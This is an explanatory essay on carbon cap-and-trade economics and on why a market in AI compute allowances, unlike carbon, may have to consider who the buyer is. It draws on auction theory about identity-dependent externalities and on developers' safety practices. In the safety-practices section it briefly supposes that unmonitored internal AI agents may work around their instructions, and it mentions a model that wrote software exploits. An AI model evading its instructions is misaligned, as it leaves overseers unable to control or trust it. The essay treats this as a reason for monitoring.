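# Why a compute buyer's identity matters when an emitter's identity does not

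## How a carbon market works and why it can ignore who buys

Cap-and-trade limits pollution through a market. A government caps the total amount that a group of polluters may emit, issues permits that add up to the cap, and lets the polluters trade them. The European Union opened the world's largest carbon trading system in 2005, and China, California and South Korea now run their own. In a World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph puts the fall in emissions under the European scheme at roughly 47%, although regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed.

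In the past few years, several writers have proposed limits on computing power, the main physical input to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these proposals would let companies trade shares of the total, though no such market exists yet. The trading proposals follow carbon markets in having the regulator fix the total and almost entirely ignore who ends up with the permits. This approach makes sense for carbon dioxide (CO2) because of a fact about the atmosphere that may have no counterpart in computing.

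### Cap, allowance and trade

Pollution is the textbook case of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that governments should tax each unit of pollution by the amount of harm it does, and this was economists' only remedy until 1960. Hahn and Stavins (2010), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, explain that governments seldom did this because officials rarely know enough to set the right rate, and because companies have to pay both for the cuts they make and for the tax on whatever they still emit. In 1960, Ronald Coase instead treated pollution as a problem of unclear property rights. Building on this idea, Thomas Crocker in 1966 and John Dales in 1968 each proposed that governments decide how much pollution to allow, hand out rights to that amount, and let polluters trade them.

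The cap is the fixed total of emissions allowed. An allowance is a tradable right to emit one unit, usually one ton of CO2. The regulator may give allowances away or auction them. At the end of each period, every polluter surrenders one allowance for each ton it emitted and pays a heavy penalty if it falls short. A polluter with spare allowances can sell them, and many systems let it save them for later years.

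Suppose two plants, A and B, each emit 100 tons a year. The regulator sets a cap of 120 tons and gives each plant 60 allowances, so each must cut 40 tons or buy more allowances. Cutting a ton costs A $20 and costs B, which runs older equipment, $80. If the plants cannot trade, A spends $800 and B spends $3,200, so meeting the cap costs $4,000. If A can sell 40 allowances to B, A must cut 80 tons, which costs $1,600, and B doesn't have to cut any.

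| | Allowances held | Tons emitted | Tons cut | Cost of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without trade | 60 | 60 | 40 | $800 |
| B, without trade | 60 | 60 | 40 | $3,200 |
| A, after selling 40 allowances | 20 | 20 | 80 | $1,600 |
| B, after buying 40 allowances | 100 | 100 | 0 | $0 |

Emissions come to 120 tons either way, and the trade saves $2,400. Economists call this saving the gains from trade. The price of an allowance determines how the plants share it. At $50 each, A receives $2,000 and spends an extra $800 on cuts, while B pays $2,000 to avoid $3,200 of cuts, so each gains $1,200. Any price between $20 and $80 leaves both better off. The regulator never had to find out what a cut costs at either plant. That is a large part of the attraction, since the plants know their own costs and have good reason to misstate them to an official.

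At real plants, each further ton of emissions costs more to cut than the last. Trading continues until the last ton cut costs the same at every plant, because as long as those costs differ, someone can still profit from a sale.

The starting split makes no difference to where the allowances end up. If A gets 100 allowances and B gets 20, B will buy 80 from A. The plants finish where they did before, with A emitting 20 tons and B emitting 100. B is poorer and A is richer, but total emissions and the total cost of the cuts are the same. Hahn and Stavins call this the independence property and credit David Montgomery with proving it rigorously in 1972. Politicians have made use of it. During the US Senate's debate on the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, electricity generators in Ohio, which burned high-sulfur coal, won bonus allowances, and the bill won the support of Ohio's senator John Glenn.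 Favours of this kind usually weaken a law or make it more expensive, but under a cap they mostly redistribute money.

Hahn and Stavins discuss six conditions that may cause this property to fail, including market power and the cost of finding and bargaining with a trading partner. A company large enough to move the price may hold back allowances when selling, or buy fewer than it needs when buying. It may even buy extra allowances to raise its competitors' costs. A trader's identity can therefore affect the price of allowances and the cost of meeting the cap. It doesn't change the number of allowances, which the regulator sets, so a large company that hoards them puts no additional carbon into the air.

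### The condition on harm

All of this concerns who ends up with the allowances and what the cuts cost. Whether the public should care who gets them depends instead on how emissions cause harm.

Let E1 be the emissions of the first plant, E2 those of the second, and so on, and let D be the harm to everyone. A carbon market rests on the assumption that

D = D(E1 + E2 + ...)

Harm depends only on total emissions, so one more ton adds the same harm whichever plant emits it. When A sells 40 allowances to B, E1 falls by 40 and E2 rises by 40. The total stays at 120, so D does not change. The trade changes only costs, so the regulator can let price determine who buys.

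The assumption is only that the damage a ton does doesn't depend on who released it. The hundredth ton may still do far more damage than the first, and a regulator who worries about that should set a lower cap. For the warming effect of CO2, the assumption is very nearly true because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and stays there much longer than the mixing takes. A ton from a steelworks in Poland therefore warms the planet as much as a ton from a power station in Spain.

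Location matters more for the other pollutants that come out of the same chimney. Burning coal or oil also releases soot, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which harm the people who live nearby. Suppose A stands in empty country and B beside a town, and each additional ton of CO2 from B comes with $60 of damage to its neighbours' health. The sale of 40 allowances would then cause $2,400 of damage and wipe out the saving from the trade. Economists saw early on that location could matter. Montgomery's proof, as Hahn and Stavins point out in a footnote, dealt with permits defined by air quality at many separate measuring points, so a plant needed permits according to where its pollution landed. Carbon markets don't use such permits. Governments leave local pollutants to other laws and use the carbon price to address warming, which is reasonable as long as the other laws work.

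### What carbon registries check

Carbon markets require buyers to identify themselves. Allowances are entries in an electronic registry, and a buyer needs an account there. Access is fairly open. In Malta, an entity that wishes to trade allowances may open a trading account, according to the Climate Action Authority, which runs the country's part of the EU registry. The owner cannot use this account to meet the duty to surrender allowances for emissions, so the owner may be a bank or broker that runs no emitting plant.

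The grounds for refusing an applicant have little to do with emissions. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 389/2013* (2013), a national administrator could refuse an account if the applicant's documents were false or incomplete, or if the applicant or one of its directors was under investigation or had been convicted in the previous five years for fraud involving allowances, money laundering, terrorist financing or another serious crime that the account might be used for. The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* explains that Regulation 2019/1122 has replaced these rules for accounts in the EU's own trading system. The 2013 rules still apply to accounts for units under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

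Administrators have had reason to worry about crime. In 2009 and 2010, fraudsters exploited how European countries charged value-added tax on allowances. A trader would buy allowances tax-free from another member state, sell them at home with the tax added, and disappear before handing the tax to the state. The public lost tax revenue, but the cap held throughout. Money laundering remains a concern. Umweltbundesamt's *EU ETS* (2023), a study from Germany's environment agency, surveyed 1,889 holders of operator accounts and 222 holders of trading accounts online between November 2020 and February 2021. It projected around 3,300 sets of transactions from the suspicious patterns that respondents described. The figure is rough because only about a third of the account holders contacted replied.

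The law's treatment of completed sales helps explain what these checks are for. The current EU registry regulation requires allowances to be "fully fungible", meaning that they are interchangeable. A sale is final once the short period for reversing it has passed. A victim of fraud may still sue for restitution, but only if the claim does not reverse the transfer. This rule makes sense for carbon because a ton emitted under a stolen allowance does no more harm than one emitted by the rightful owner, and money can compensate the victim.

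### From tons to operations

Compute is computing power used to train or run AI models. Its two common units are the operation and the chip-hour. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, written as FLOP, for "floating-point operation". A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Developers use compute to build a model in a training run, in which thousands of chips work through a huge body of data and adjust billions or trillions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers also use compute to run the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference.

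*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the largest training runs at close to 10²⁷ operations and estimates that an average question to a model with half a trillion weights takes about 8 × 10¹⁴. On those figures, one large training run uses about as many operations as 1.25 trillion questions. That equals about 500 days of prompts to OpenAI's models, at the paper's figure of 2.5 billion a day.

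A compute allowance would permit its holder to use one unit of compute, just as a carbon allowance permits one ton of emissions. If the unit were 10²⁴ operations, a company planning a run of 10²⁷ would have to surrender a thousand allowances. Counting compute would be feasible because cloud providers already track use by the chip-hour, as Christoph notes, and an inspector can check a physical quantity more easily than a claim about what a model can do.

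A holder could use a thousand compute allowances to train a new model, answer customers for more than a year, or run a very long programme of safety tests. Training a model uses up the allowances, but the weights remain and can be run again, changed or stolen. A ton of CO2 does its damage without any further decision by the emitter. Christoph, who favours a market in compute, concedes that "Compute is not harm". An operation on a chip does almost no damage by itself, apart from the electricity it takes, and any further damage depends on what the holder builds and then does with it.

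### Proposals for limiting compute

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted an international treaty for what they called a global compute cap. The cap applies to each AI system separately. Countries would ban any system that took more than 10²⁴ operations to develop, and would meet at least once a year to review the threshold, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. The treaty doesn't limit total compute, since any number of developers could each stay below the threshold, and so it gives companies nothing to trade. However, developers working between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations would have to show that they follow the appropriate regulations and safeguards, which in the draft's examples include information security, risk assessments and outside audits, so two developers with identical chips and plans could be treated differently.

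Bornstein and Bedi come closer to a carbon market. Their "AI Allowances" are units of electrical power, and a company would need them to run models for consumers. Training is exempt, because they fear that a limit on all compute would be unrealistic and would damage research. Their aims are to cut the energy that AI consumes and to help academics and small companies, who could earn money by being efficient and selling what they do not need. A governing body would give allowances away each year according to the formula

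A = O × B × C

where O is the number of operations the company performs, B is a benchmark for the power each operation should take, and C is an adjustment for the particular company. Take a company that performs 1,000 units of computation, with a benchmark of one watt per unit and no adjustment. It receives allowances for 1,000 watts. If its own equipment needs only 0.8 watts per unit, it uses 800 and can sell the other 200.

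This scheme is in effect a tradable efficiency standard, which is a softer limit than a carbon cap. A company that performs more operations qualifies for more allowances, so the total can grow with the industry unless the regulator tightens the benchmark fast enough to offset that growth.

Bornstein and Bedi also work out how a company would respond. They assume that more computation improves a model's performance, with shrinking returns that depend on a number k, that each operation costs the company a, and that allowances sell at a price of b per operation. Without the scheme, the company's best choice is to perform

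x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

operations. With the scheme it is

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

which is always smaller, since an operation now uses up something the company could have sold. If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, use falls from 10 to about 7.1. The price b is an assumption of the model. Bornstein and Bedi do not derive it from a cap and the demands of many companies, so the result shows the direction of the effect and tells a regulator little about its size.

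The second formula does not include the company's own allocation, which determines how many allowances the company buys or sells but not how much computation it performs. This is the independence property again, and it creates a problem for anyone who wants to keep compute away from a particular firm. In their account of carbon markets, Bornstein and Bedi mention that a regulator can set C below one to penalise past violations or monopolistic conduct. Under their own model, a company that receives fewer allowances for this reason buys the difference. The penalty costs it money but does not change its use of compute. A regulator who cares where compute ends up therefore has to watch the sales as well as the first allocation.

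This hardly matters for Bornstein and Bedi's purpose, which is to limit the pollution from generating electricity. A megawatt-hour drawn from the same grid causes the same pollution whichever company's chips use it, so their scheme can ignore the buyer for the same reason a carbon market can. Elsewhere in the paper they worry about a handful of companies reaching human-level AI with goals that diverge from the public's, but the trading rules don't address that.

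Other proposals address the danger from advanced AI directly. Christoph wants tradable permits for large training runs, with higher charges for developers with weaker safeguards. The most ambitious plan is in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group in the United States. Its "Plan A" is a recommendation written as a scenario, in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and the world delays superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. In the scenario, as quoted in the commentary *Plan A by AI 2040*, the participating countries limit growth in their production of robots and compute to fourfold a year. By 2032 the American cap on compute is equivalent to 5 billion H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, and permits have become the expensive bottleneck.

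If these permits were allocated by price alone, companies would trade compute just as they trade carbon allowances. But under Plan A, the cap is accompanied by other conditions. All AI research is public, governments monitor the data centres, and dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Buyers would then differ much less than AI companies do today, and a regulator might reasonably allocate compute by price. Without those conditions, allocating compute by price would give it to the highest bidder, however careless or hostile.

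*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later paper by two people who helped write the plan, suggests a nearer-term measure that separates compute by use. AI companies would disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. Companies would then shift compute from research that makes models more capable to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by one year. If they are right, two companies with the same amount of compute can add very different amounts of danger, depending on how they use it.

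A carbon market can ignore who buys allowances because the harm from CO2 depends only on total emissions. The same assumption may not hold for compute. Let C1, C2 and so on be the compute that each holder uses, and let R be the risk that advanced AI poses to everyone else. If R depends only on the total, so that R = R(C1 + C2 + ...), a regulator can sell compute allowances to anyone. If R also depends on how compute is divided among its holders, a sale can raise the risk even when the total stays the same. Economists call this effect an identity-dependent externality.

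## What a market does when the harm depends on the buyer

An early model of identity-dependent externalities came from a paper about nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited a huge arsenal, including 176 intercontinental missiles. Steven Miller estimated in 1993 that maintaining it would cost more than $5 billion a year. Several countries, some of them in the Middle East, wanted fissile material or whole weapons. The United States and Russia had no use for the old missiles but feared what other buyers might do with them. In effect, the two powers paid Ukraine not to sell. Ukraine agreed to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and began dismantling the weapons. In 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling and another $200 million from President Clinton. Russia apparently cancelled about $900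 million of Ukrainian debt.

In most auction theory, losing bidders don't care who wins. In the model that Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti present in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (1996), they may care a great deal, and they can't protect themselves by staying out of the auction, because they suffer the consequences of the sale either way. The model also fits a patent that cuts costs for one of several rival manufacturers, or a hazardous plant that some town has to host.

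### Values and harms

A seller has one good that cannot be divided. If buyer i gets it, i gains v(i) from owning it and each other buyer j loses h(i, j). The harms form a matrix with a row for each possible owner and a column for each possible victim. The entries can all differ, since a missile sold to one state may threaten its neighbour but not a distant country. If nobody buys, everyone's payoff is zero.

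The price moves money from the buyer to the seller and leaves the total unchanged. The net gain to everyone from a sale to i is therefore

W(i) = v(i) − [h(i, 1) + h(i, 2) + ...]

The efficient rule is to sell to the buyer with the largest W, and to keep the good if W is negative for every buyer. For a ton of CO2, the bracketed term is the same for every buyer, so the buyer with the highest value also has the highest W.

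If everyone knows all the values and harms, a seller who cares only about revenue will follow the efficient rule. It does so by making threats. The seller announces that if a buyer refuses to take part, the good will go to whichever rival would hurt that buyer most. Each buyer will pay up to the full amount of that harm to prevent it, even if it gets nothing else for its money. The seller's revenue comes to

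(the sum of each buyer's worst possible harm) + (the largest W, or zero if every W is negative)

The first part doesn't depend on who ends up with the good, so the seller earns most by maximizing the second part, which means choosing the efficient owner. If every W is negative, the seller collects the payments and sells to nobody, much as Ukraine did.

This good outcome requires a seller who can commit to carrying out its threats, and victims who know what they stand to lose and can pay to avoid it. The United States and Russia met the second condition, but most of the people at risk from advanced AI would not be bidding for compute.

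### An example with three companies

In a hypothetical auction, three AI companies, X, Y and Z, bid for one block of compute allowances. All the harm falls on people outside the auction.

| | Value to the buyer | Harm to others | Value minus a uniform charge of 58.3 | Value minus the buyer's own harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 20 | 41.7 | 80 |
| Y | 120 | 150 | 61.7 | −30 |
| Z | 90 | 5 | 31.7 | 85 |

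In an ordinary auction, Y wins at a price of about 100, the point at which X drops out. Y gains 20, the seller gains 100 and other people lose 150, for a net loss of 30. Selling to nobody would have been better. Selling to Z, the lowest bidder, would have been best, with a net gain of 85.

A regulator can't correct this with a uniform charge equal to the average harm, 58.3, because every company would pay the same amount and Y would still bid the most. Raising the charge makes things worse, because Z drops out at 90 and X at 100, while Y stays in until 120. Any uniform charge high enough to exclude Y therefore also excludes the two safer companies.

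A charge equal to each buyer's own harm puts Z first and makes the purchase unprofitable for Y. But to set the charge, the regulator has to know that Y's harm is 150 and Z's is 5.

Perhaps Y's rivals would solve the problem by outbidding it, if they were among the people it might harm. A survey by two of the same economists, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, gives reasons for doubt. When bidders fear each other, what a bidder will pay depends on who it thinks will win otherwise. Suppose three firms each value a good at 10. Firms 1 and 2 are bitter rivals, and each loses 6 if the other gets it. Firm 3 loses 4 if either of them gets it. If firm 3 gets it, firms 1 and 2 lose only 2 each. (The numbers are invented, but they fit the conditions of an example in the survey.)

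If firms 1 and 2 each expect the other to win, each will bid up to 16, and one of them buys at that price. The net gain is 10 − 6 − 4, or zero. If they instead expect firm 3 to win, they expect less harm from losing, and firm 3 buys at 12 for a net gain of 6. Both outcomes are stable. In this example the worse owner pays the higher price, so a regulator can't treat a high price as a sign that the good has gone to the right owner.

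Potential victims may also rely on each other to outbid a harmful buyer. In another example from the survey, two established firms have no use for a good, but each would lose heavily if a newcomer bought it. Each is willing to outbid the newcomer but would rather the other firm paid. At least one of them will therefore sometimes stay out of the auction, and if both do, the newcomer wins. The temptation to rely on others can only grow when there are billions of potential victims.

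### Why bids cannot reveal danger

So far we have assumed that the harms are public knowledge. In reality, an AI company knows far more than a regulator about its own plans and precautions. The regulator could ask each company how dangerous it is, offer cheaper allowances to companies that say they are safe, or design a cleverer procedure that gets them to reveal the truth.

Jehiel and colleagues showed that no such procedure can work if it relies only on what buyers choose to reveal. In this part of their paper, each buyer privately knows its own value and the harm it would do, which falls equally on every other buyer. Knowing one buyer's value and harm doesn't help predict another's. The revelation principle, a standard result, states that the seller can match the outcome of any procedure, however complicated, by asking buyers to report their values and harms under rules that make honesty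 their best strategy. This lets Jehiel and colleagues cover every possible procedure by studying only such rules, which economists call truthful mechanisms.

The paper's Proposition 2 states that in any truthful mechanism, a buyer's chance of winning cannot fall when the buyer reports a higher value and cannot depend on the reported harm.

To see why, imagine two versions of Y. Both value the allowances at 120, but one would do harm of 5 and the other 150. Each possible report gives Y some chance q of winning and some expected cost c, which includes its payment and any harm it expects if a rival wins. A version of Y with value v picks the report with the largest

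q × v − c

Y's own harm does not appear in this expression because other people bear it. The safe and dangerous versions of Y therefore face the same choice. If reporting low harm improved Y's chance of winning on good terms, the dangerous version would report it too. Paying companies to admit that they are dangerous also fails, because the safe version would claim to be dangerous to collect the payment.

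Once Y's value v can vary, the regulator can't separate the two versions of Y by offering a pair of options between which Y is indifferent and asking the dangerous version to choose the one with the lower chance of winning. Both versions get the same best payoff at every v, and that payoff rises with v at a rate equal to the chance of winning, q. Both versions must therefore have the same q, except perhaps at isolated values of v where there is a tie.

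Jehiel and colleagues analyze a case with two buyers whose values and harms are all drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. To maximize revenue, the seller sells to the buyer with the higher value, but only if that value is above 0.75. Without the externality, the threshold would be 0.5. Suppose one buyer has a value of 0.8 and a harm of 0.9, and the other has a value of 0.7 and a harm of 0.1. The first buyer wins, for a net loss of 0.1, although selling to the second would have brought a net gain of 0.6.

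A regulator that cared about net gain rather than revenue would do somewhat better. Its best policy is to sell to the higher bidder whenever that bidder's value exceeds 0.5, the average harm, which on the same assumptions yields an average net gain of about 0.21 per auction. If the regulator could observe each buyer's harm directly, it could raise the average to about 0.28, roughly a third more, but no change to the bidding rules can achieve that increase.

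The regulator therefore needs evidence from outside the bids, such as an inspection or a company's record. In the theory, the seller's optimal rule subtracts from each buyer's value the harm the seller expects from that buyer. If the seller knows nothing that distinguishes the buyers, it deducts the same amount for each, and the highest bidder wins. If an inspection suggests that Y's harm is about 150 and Z's about 5, the regulator can deduct more for Y than for Z before it compares their bids. Gathering such evidence is the task of screening, which is a separate problem.

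### When value and harm go together

Bids carry information about harm if the two are correlated. A company may want compute badly because it plans to do something dangerous with it. Jehiel and colleagues consider the extreme case in which the harm is an exact function of how much the buyer values the purchase, so an honest bid would fully reveal the harm.

If harm rises with value but more slowly, the highest bidder is still the best holder, and the regulator can use the winning bid to judge whether to sell at all. If harm rises faster than value, the regulator may know which buyer is dangerous and still be unable to select a safer one. Suppose harm equals the square of the value divided by 100, and three companies have values of 50, 90 and 120. Their harms are 25, 81 and 144, so their net gains are 25, 9 and −24. The regulator would like the company with the lowest value to win. But by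 Proposition 2 a higher bid can never reduce a buyer's chances of winning, because if a bid of 50 won, all three companies would bid 50. The most the regulator can do is hold a lottery or refuse to sell.

If the companies that gain most from compute are also the safest, an ordinary auction works well. Theory alone cannot settle whether this condition holds for AI, and the answer may change from one auction to the next.

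### Other ways to learn about the harm

The difficulty is that the buyer holds the information and someone else bears the harm. A regulator can get honest answers when victims know their own losses and can take part. Jehiel and Moldovanu point to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each participant reports what every outcome is worth to it. The regulator chooses the outcome with the highest total, and each participant pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others.

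Suppose a public agency joins the auction of allowances and reports that it would lose 20 if X won, 150 if Y won and 5 if Z won. Z wins and pays 85, which is the 5 in harm plus the net gain of 80 that a sale to X would have produced. Y could win only by exaggerating its value, and would then have to pay 235 for allowances it values at 120. The agency itself pays 30, because without its report the allowances would have gone to Y, which values them at 120, instead of Z, which values them at 90. This payment discourages the agency from exaggerating its losses. The scheme gives everyone a reason to be honest, but the agency would still have to investigate the companies to find out the three losses.

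When only the buyers have the relevant knowledge, the prospects for an efficient outcome are poor. In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999) found that if private information has several dimensions, such as a value and a harm, truthful mechanisms reach the efficient outcome only in special cases. In their 2005 survey, they discuss two ways around this. One applies when companies' private information is correlated. A company's beliefs about a rival then reveal something about the company, and a regulator can reward accurate beliefs, but the rewards and penalties have to be enormous if the correlation is weak.

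Claudio Mezzetti proposed the other solution, which is to delay payments until participants have seen how the outcome affected them. Jehiel and Moldovanu object that this may take years, and that by then participants have nothing to gain from reporting their losses honestly. With AI, a company responsible for a catastrophe might also be unable to pay for it, or there might be nobody left to collect.

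### What resale does to a careful first allocation

Suppose the regulator learns the three harms and gives the allowances to Z. Z values them at 90 and Y values them at 120. If Z may resell, it can sell to Y for 105, and each company gains 15. The harm to everyone else rises from 5 to 150. A charge based on Z's harm would not prevent this if Z paid it only at the first sale, because Y would then pay nothing for the harm it does.

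Jehiel and Moldovanu studied this problem in *Resale markets and the assignment of property rights* (1999). According to their later survey, the model has one indivisible good and a distant deadline at which the current owner must use it. Until then, whoever owns the good can offer to sell it to anyone. Everyone knows all the values and harms. Nobody can make binding promises about the future, such as a promise not to resell.

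Jehiel and Moldovanu found that the identity of the first owner makes no difference to who owns the good at the deadline. This resembles the independence property of carbon markets, which is reassuring there because the allowances end up where they save the most money. With identity-dependent externalities, the final owner may be the wrong one, and the regulator cannot change that by choosing the first owner more carefully. The earlier version of their paper, *Resale Markets and the Assignment of Property Rights* (1995), described independence and efficiency as "logically unrelated".

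The survey illustrates the result with four firms:

| Owner at the deadline | Value to the owner | Total loss to the other three | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Firm 2 | 10.1 | 4 | 6.1 |
| Firm 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Firm 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

Firm 1 is the best owner, but if at least two rounds of trading remain, firm 2 ends up with the good no matter who had it at the start.

If firm 1 owns the good in the last round and sells it to firm 2, firm 1 gives up 6.5 and suffers a loss of 1, while firm 2 gains 10.1. Together they are 2.6 better off. Firm 3 loses 1 and firm 4 loses 2, so their combined loss of 3 is larger than the others' gain, and they would pay to stop the sale. But only the owner can make offers, and if firm 1 asks them for money and they refuse, time runs out with firm 1 still owning the good. That is the outcome they want, so they have no reason to pay, and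 firm 1 sells to firm 2 instead.

The outcome changes if every firm can veto every sale. Firms 3 and 4 would demand at least 3 in compensation, and the other two can offer only 2.6, so the good stays with firm 1. Jehiel and Moldovanu report that, in general, the good ends up with the efficient owner if everyone affected must agree to each transfer. Where resale is possible, they suggest allocating the good efficiently at the start and then controlling the resale market to some extent. Some governments went further and forbade resale when they auctioned radio spectrum.

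### How well the models fit compute

These models describe the sale of a single indivisible good by a seller who has no duty to the public. A compute market would have a regulator and many small, identical allowances that companies would trade repeatedly. These differences affect some of the models' conclusions more than others.

The argument that bids cannot reveal danger carries over almost unchanged. Its key assumption is that the harm falls on others and so does not affect what the buyer will pay. Two companies with the same business plan but very different safeguards would want the same amount of compute at every price, whether they bought it in one block or a million. The argument also does not depend on the seller's motives, because Proposition 2 applies to any truthful mechanism, including one designed by a well-meaning regulator.

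The assumption is not entirely true, since an accident could also ruin the company that caused it. If X, Y and Z each expected to bear a tenth of their own harm, they would value the allowances at 98, 105 and 89.5, and Y would still win. X would outbid Y only if that share exceeded about 15%, and Z would win only if it exceeded two-thirds. A company that underestimated its own danger would also underestimate the harm it would bear.

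Jehiel and colleagues also assume that the seller cannot write a contract that limits the harm. A regulator might be able to attach conditions to an allowance and check that the holder obeys them. That would reduce the harm, but checking would again require evidence from outside the market.

The rule for choosing the best holder changes when a good can be divided, because the regulator no longer has to choose one buyer and exclude the rest. It should divide compute so that the value of the last unit, minus the harm from that unit, is the same for every company that holds any. Harm affects this comparison because it depends on who buys the compute, whereas in a carbon market it is the same for every emitter and cancels out. A company like Y might still deserve a small amount if that is too little to do anything dangerous.

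When compute is divisible, the harm from one company's share may also depend on how much its rivals hold, which a model with one good leaves out. The regulator may therefore have to judge the whole allocation at once. Selling compute in small units also does not guarantee that many companies will hold it. The survey describes an auction of four blocks of radio spectrum in which each firm may buy one or two. Suppose a firm would earn 10 with one block in a market of three firms, and 25 with two blocks in a market of two. It will pay up to 15 for a second block, which is more than the 10 that a third firm would pay to enter, so two firms end up with all four blocks.

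Trade can make matters worse even when there is more than one good, and even for carbon. Burguet and Sempere (2009), in *Trade of Permits for Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, studied trade in emission quotas between governments under the Kyoto Protocol. Climate damage aside, a large country that buys quotas will produce more goods that require emissions, which lowers their world price and hurts other countries that export them. In their three-country example, the first country would sell a small amount of quota to the second at any price above 0.64, and the second would pay up to 0.84. The trade makes those two better off by a combined 0.20 and leaves the third 0.32 worse off.

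This effect disappears if the traders are too small to move world prices, so it matters little when ordinary companies trade carbon allowances. In a compute market, the harm could come from what a holder does with its models and would not require a change in prices, so even a fairly small holder might do great harm to everyone else.

The resale result needs the most care, because the 1999 model has a deadline and lets only the owner make offers. Gomes and Jehiel (2004), in *Dynamic Processes of Social and Economic Interactions*, removed both restrictions and allowed many goods. They still found that the starting allocation has no effect in the long run, provided that traders are patient and cannot sign long-term contracts. The market may settle on an inefficient allocation or never settle. A group of traders may abandon a good allocation so that those hurt by the change will pay to restore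 it.

The long-run outcome may come too late for compute, because unused computing time can't be saved for later and a company that trains a dangerous model before anyone can trade has already done part of the damage. The initial allocation therefore matters more for compute than in these market models, though free resale would weaken its effect over time.

Gomes and Jehiel also find that patient traders will reach an efficient allocation and stay there if nobody can move away from it without the consent of everyone the move would hurt. They conclude that the rules on who must consent matter more than the starting allocation. Billions of people can't be asked to approve each sale of compute, so an authority would have to give or refuse consent on their behalf. It would need a way to tell a company like Y from a company like Z.

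## The holder's safety practices

In the hypothetical auction, company Y would do 30 times as much harm as company Z with the same block of allowances. Much of a gap like that could come from differences in what the companies test for, how closely they watch their models, whom they let use them and how long they are willing to wait, none of which a count of operations measures.

### How equal compute can carry unequal risk

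Suppose two developers each surrender allowances for a training run of 10²⁷ operations and produce equally capable models, both able to find security flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. The first developer tests for this ability and learns of it before release, while the second learns of it only after criminals have discovered it.

A dangerous-capability test gives a model tasks such as breaking into a practice network. The result depends on how hard the testers try, because a model that fails with a simple prompt may succeed with software tools and several attempts. Careful developers therefore try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. Some also run uplift trials, controlled experiments that measure how much a model improves people's ability to do something harmful.

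Developers also use their own models internally, often as agents that write code and run experiments with little supervision. A developer can monitor these agents by having people or other models read records of their actions. It can also block some actions before they happen, or limit what the agents can access. Without such measures, a developer may not notice that a model is working around its instructions.

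Safeguards against misuse apply to outside users. They include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters that catch the requests it doesn't refuse, and limits on who gets access. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mythos, a model built by the American developer Anthropic, found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits for as little as $50 a run. In June 2026 Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards, but the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days. Another developer with the same compute could have sold a model like Mythos to anyone willing to pay.

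A compute market would reflect these differences in safety practices weakly, if at all. It might even put the careful developer at a disadvantage, because testing and monitoring also use compute, so that developer would need more allowances to produce the same model.

### A decision to wait

Willingness to delay is the hardest practice to see from outside, because companies seldom announce a date they could then miss. Anthropic gave a rare public example on November 30, 2026, when its chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, and it uses a great deal of compute. Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend)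 than it had at the time. The security work concerns theft of the weights, which would give the model to someone with none of Anthropic's precautions. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay and that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The run will presumably take about as many operations in January as it would have in November, so under a compute cap, Anthropic would surrender the same number of allowances for it. If the allowances it held for the run expired in December, the company would be penalized for its caution by having to replace them.

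People disagree about how much the delay improved safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That figure doesn't include the benefit of starting the run with better security and alignment, which was Anthropic's stated purpose and whose value depends on how good the improvements turn out to be. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

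Anthropic was free to drop its earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk, and it did so in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews this criticism among others, along with Amodei's reply that the company needed the flexibility. A company's record of voluntary restraint is useful evidence for a regulator deciding who may hold compute, but it may not predict what the company will do when a rival is about to overtake it.

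### What the safety ratings found

The most recent broad comparison of developers is the fourth edition of the AI Safety Index, from July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, covering 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F against absolute standards, each in the domains they knew best, and could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

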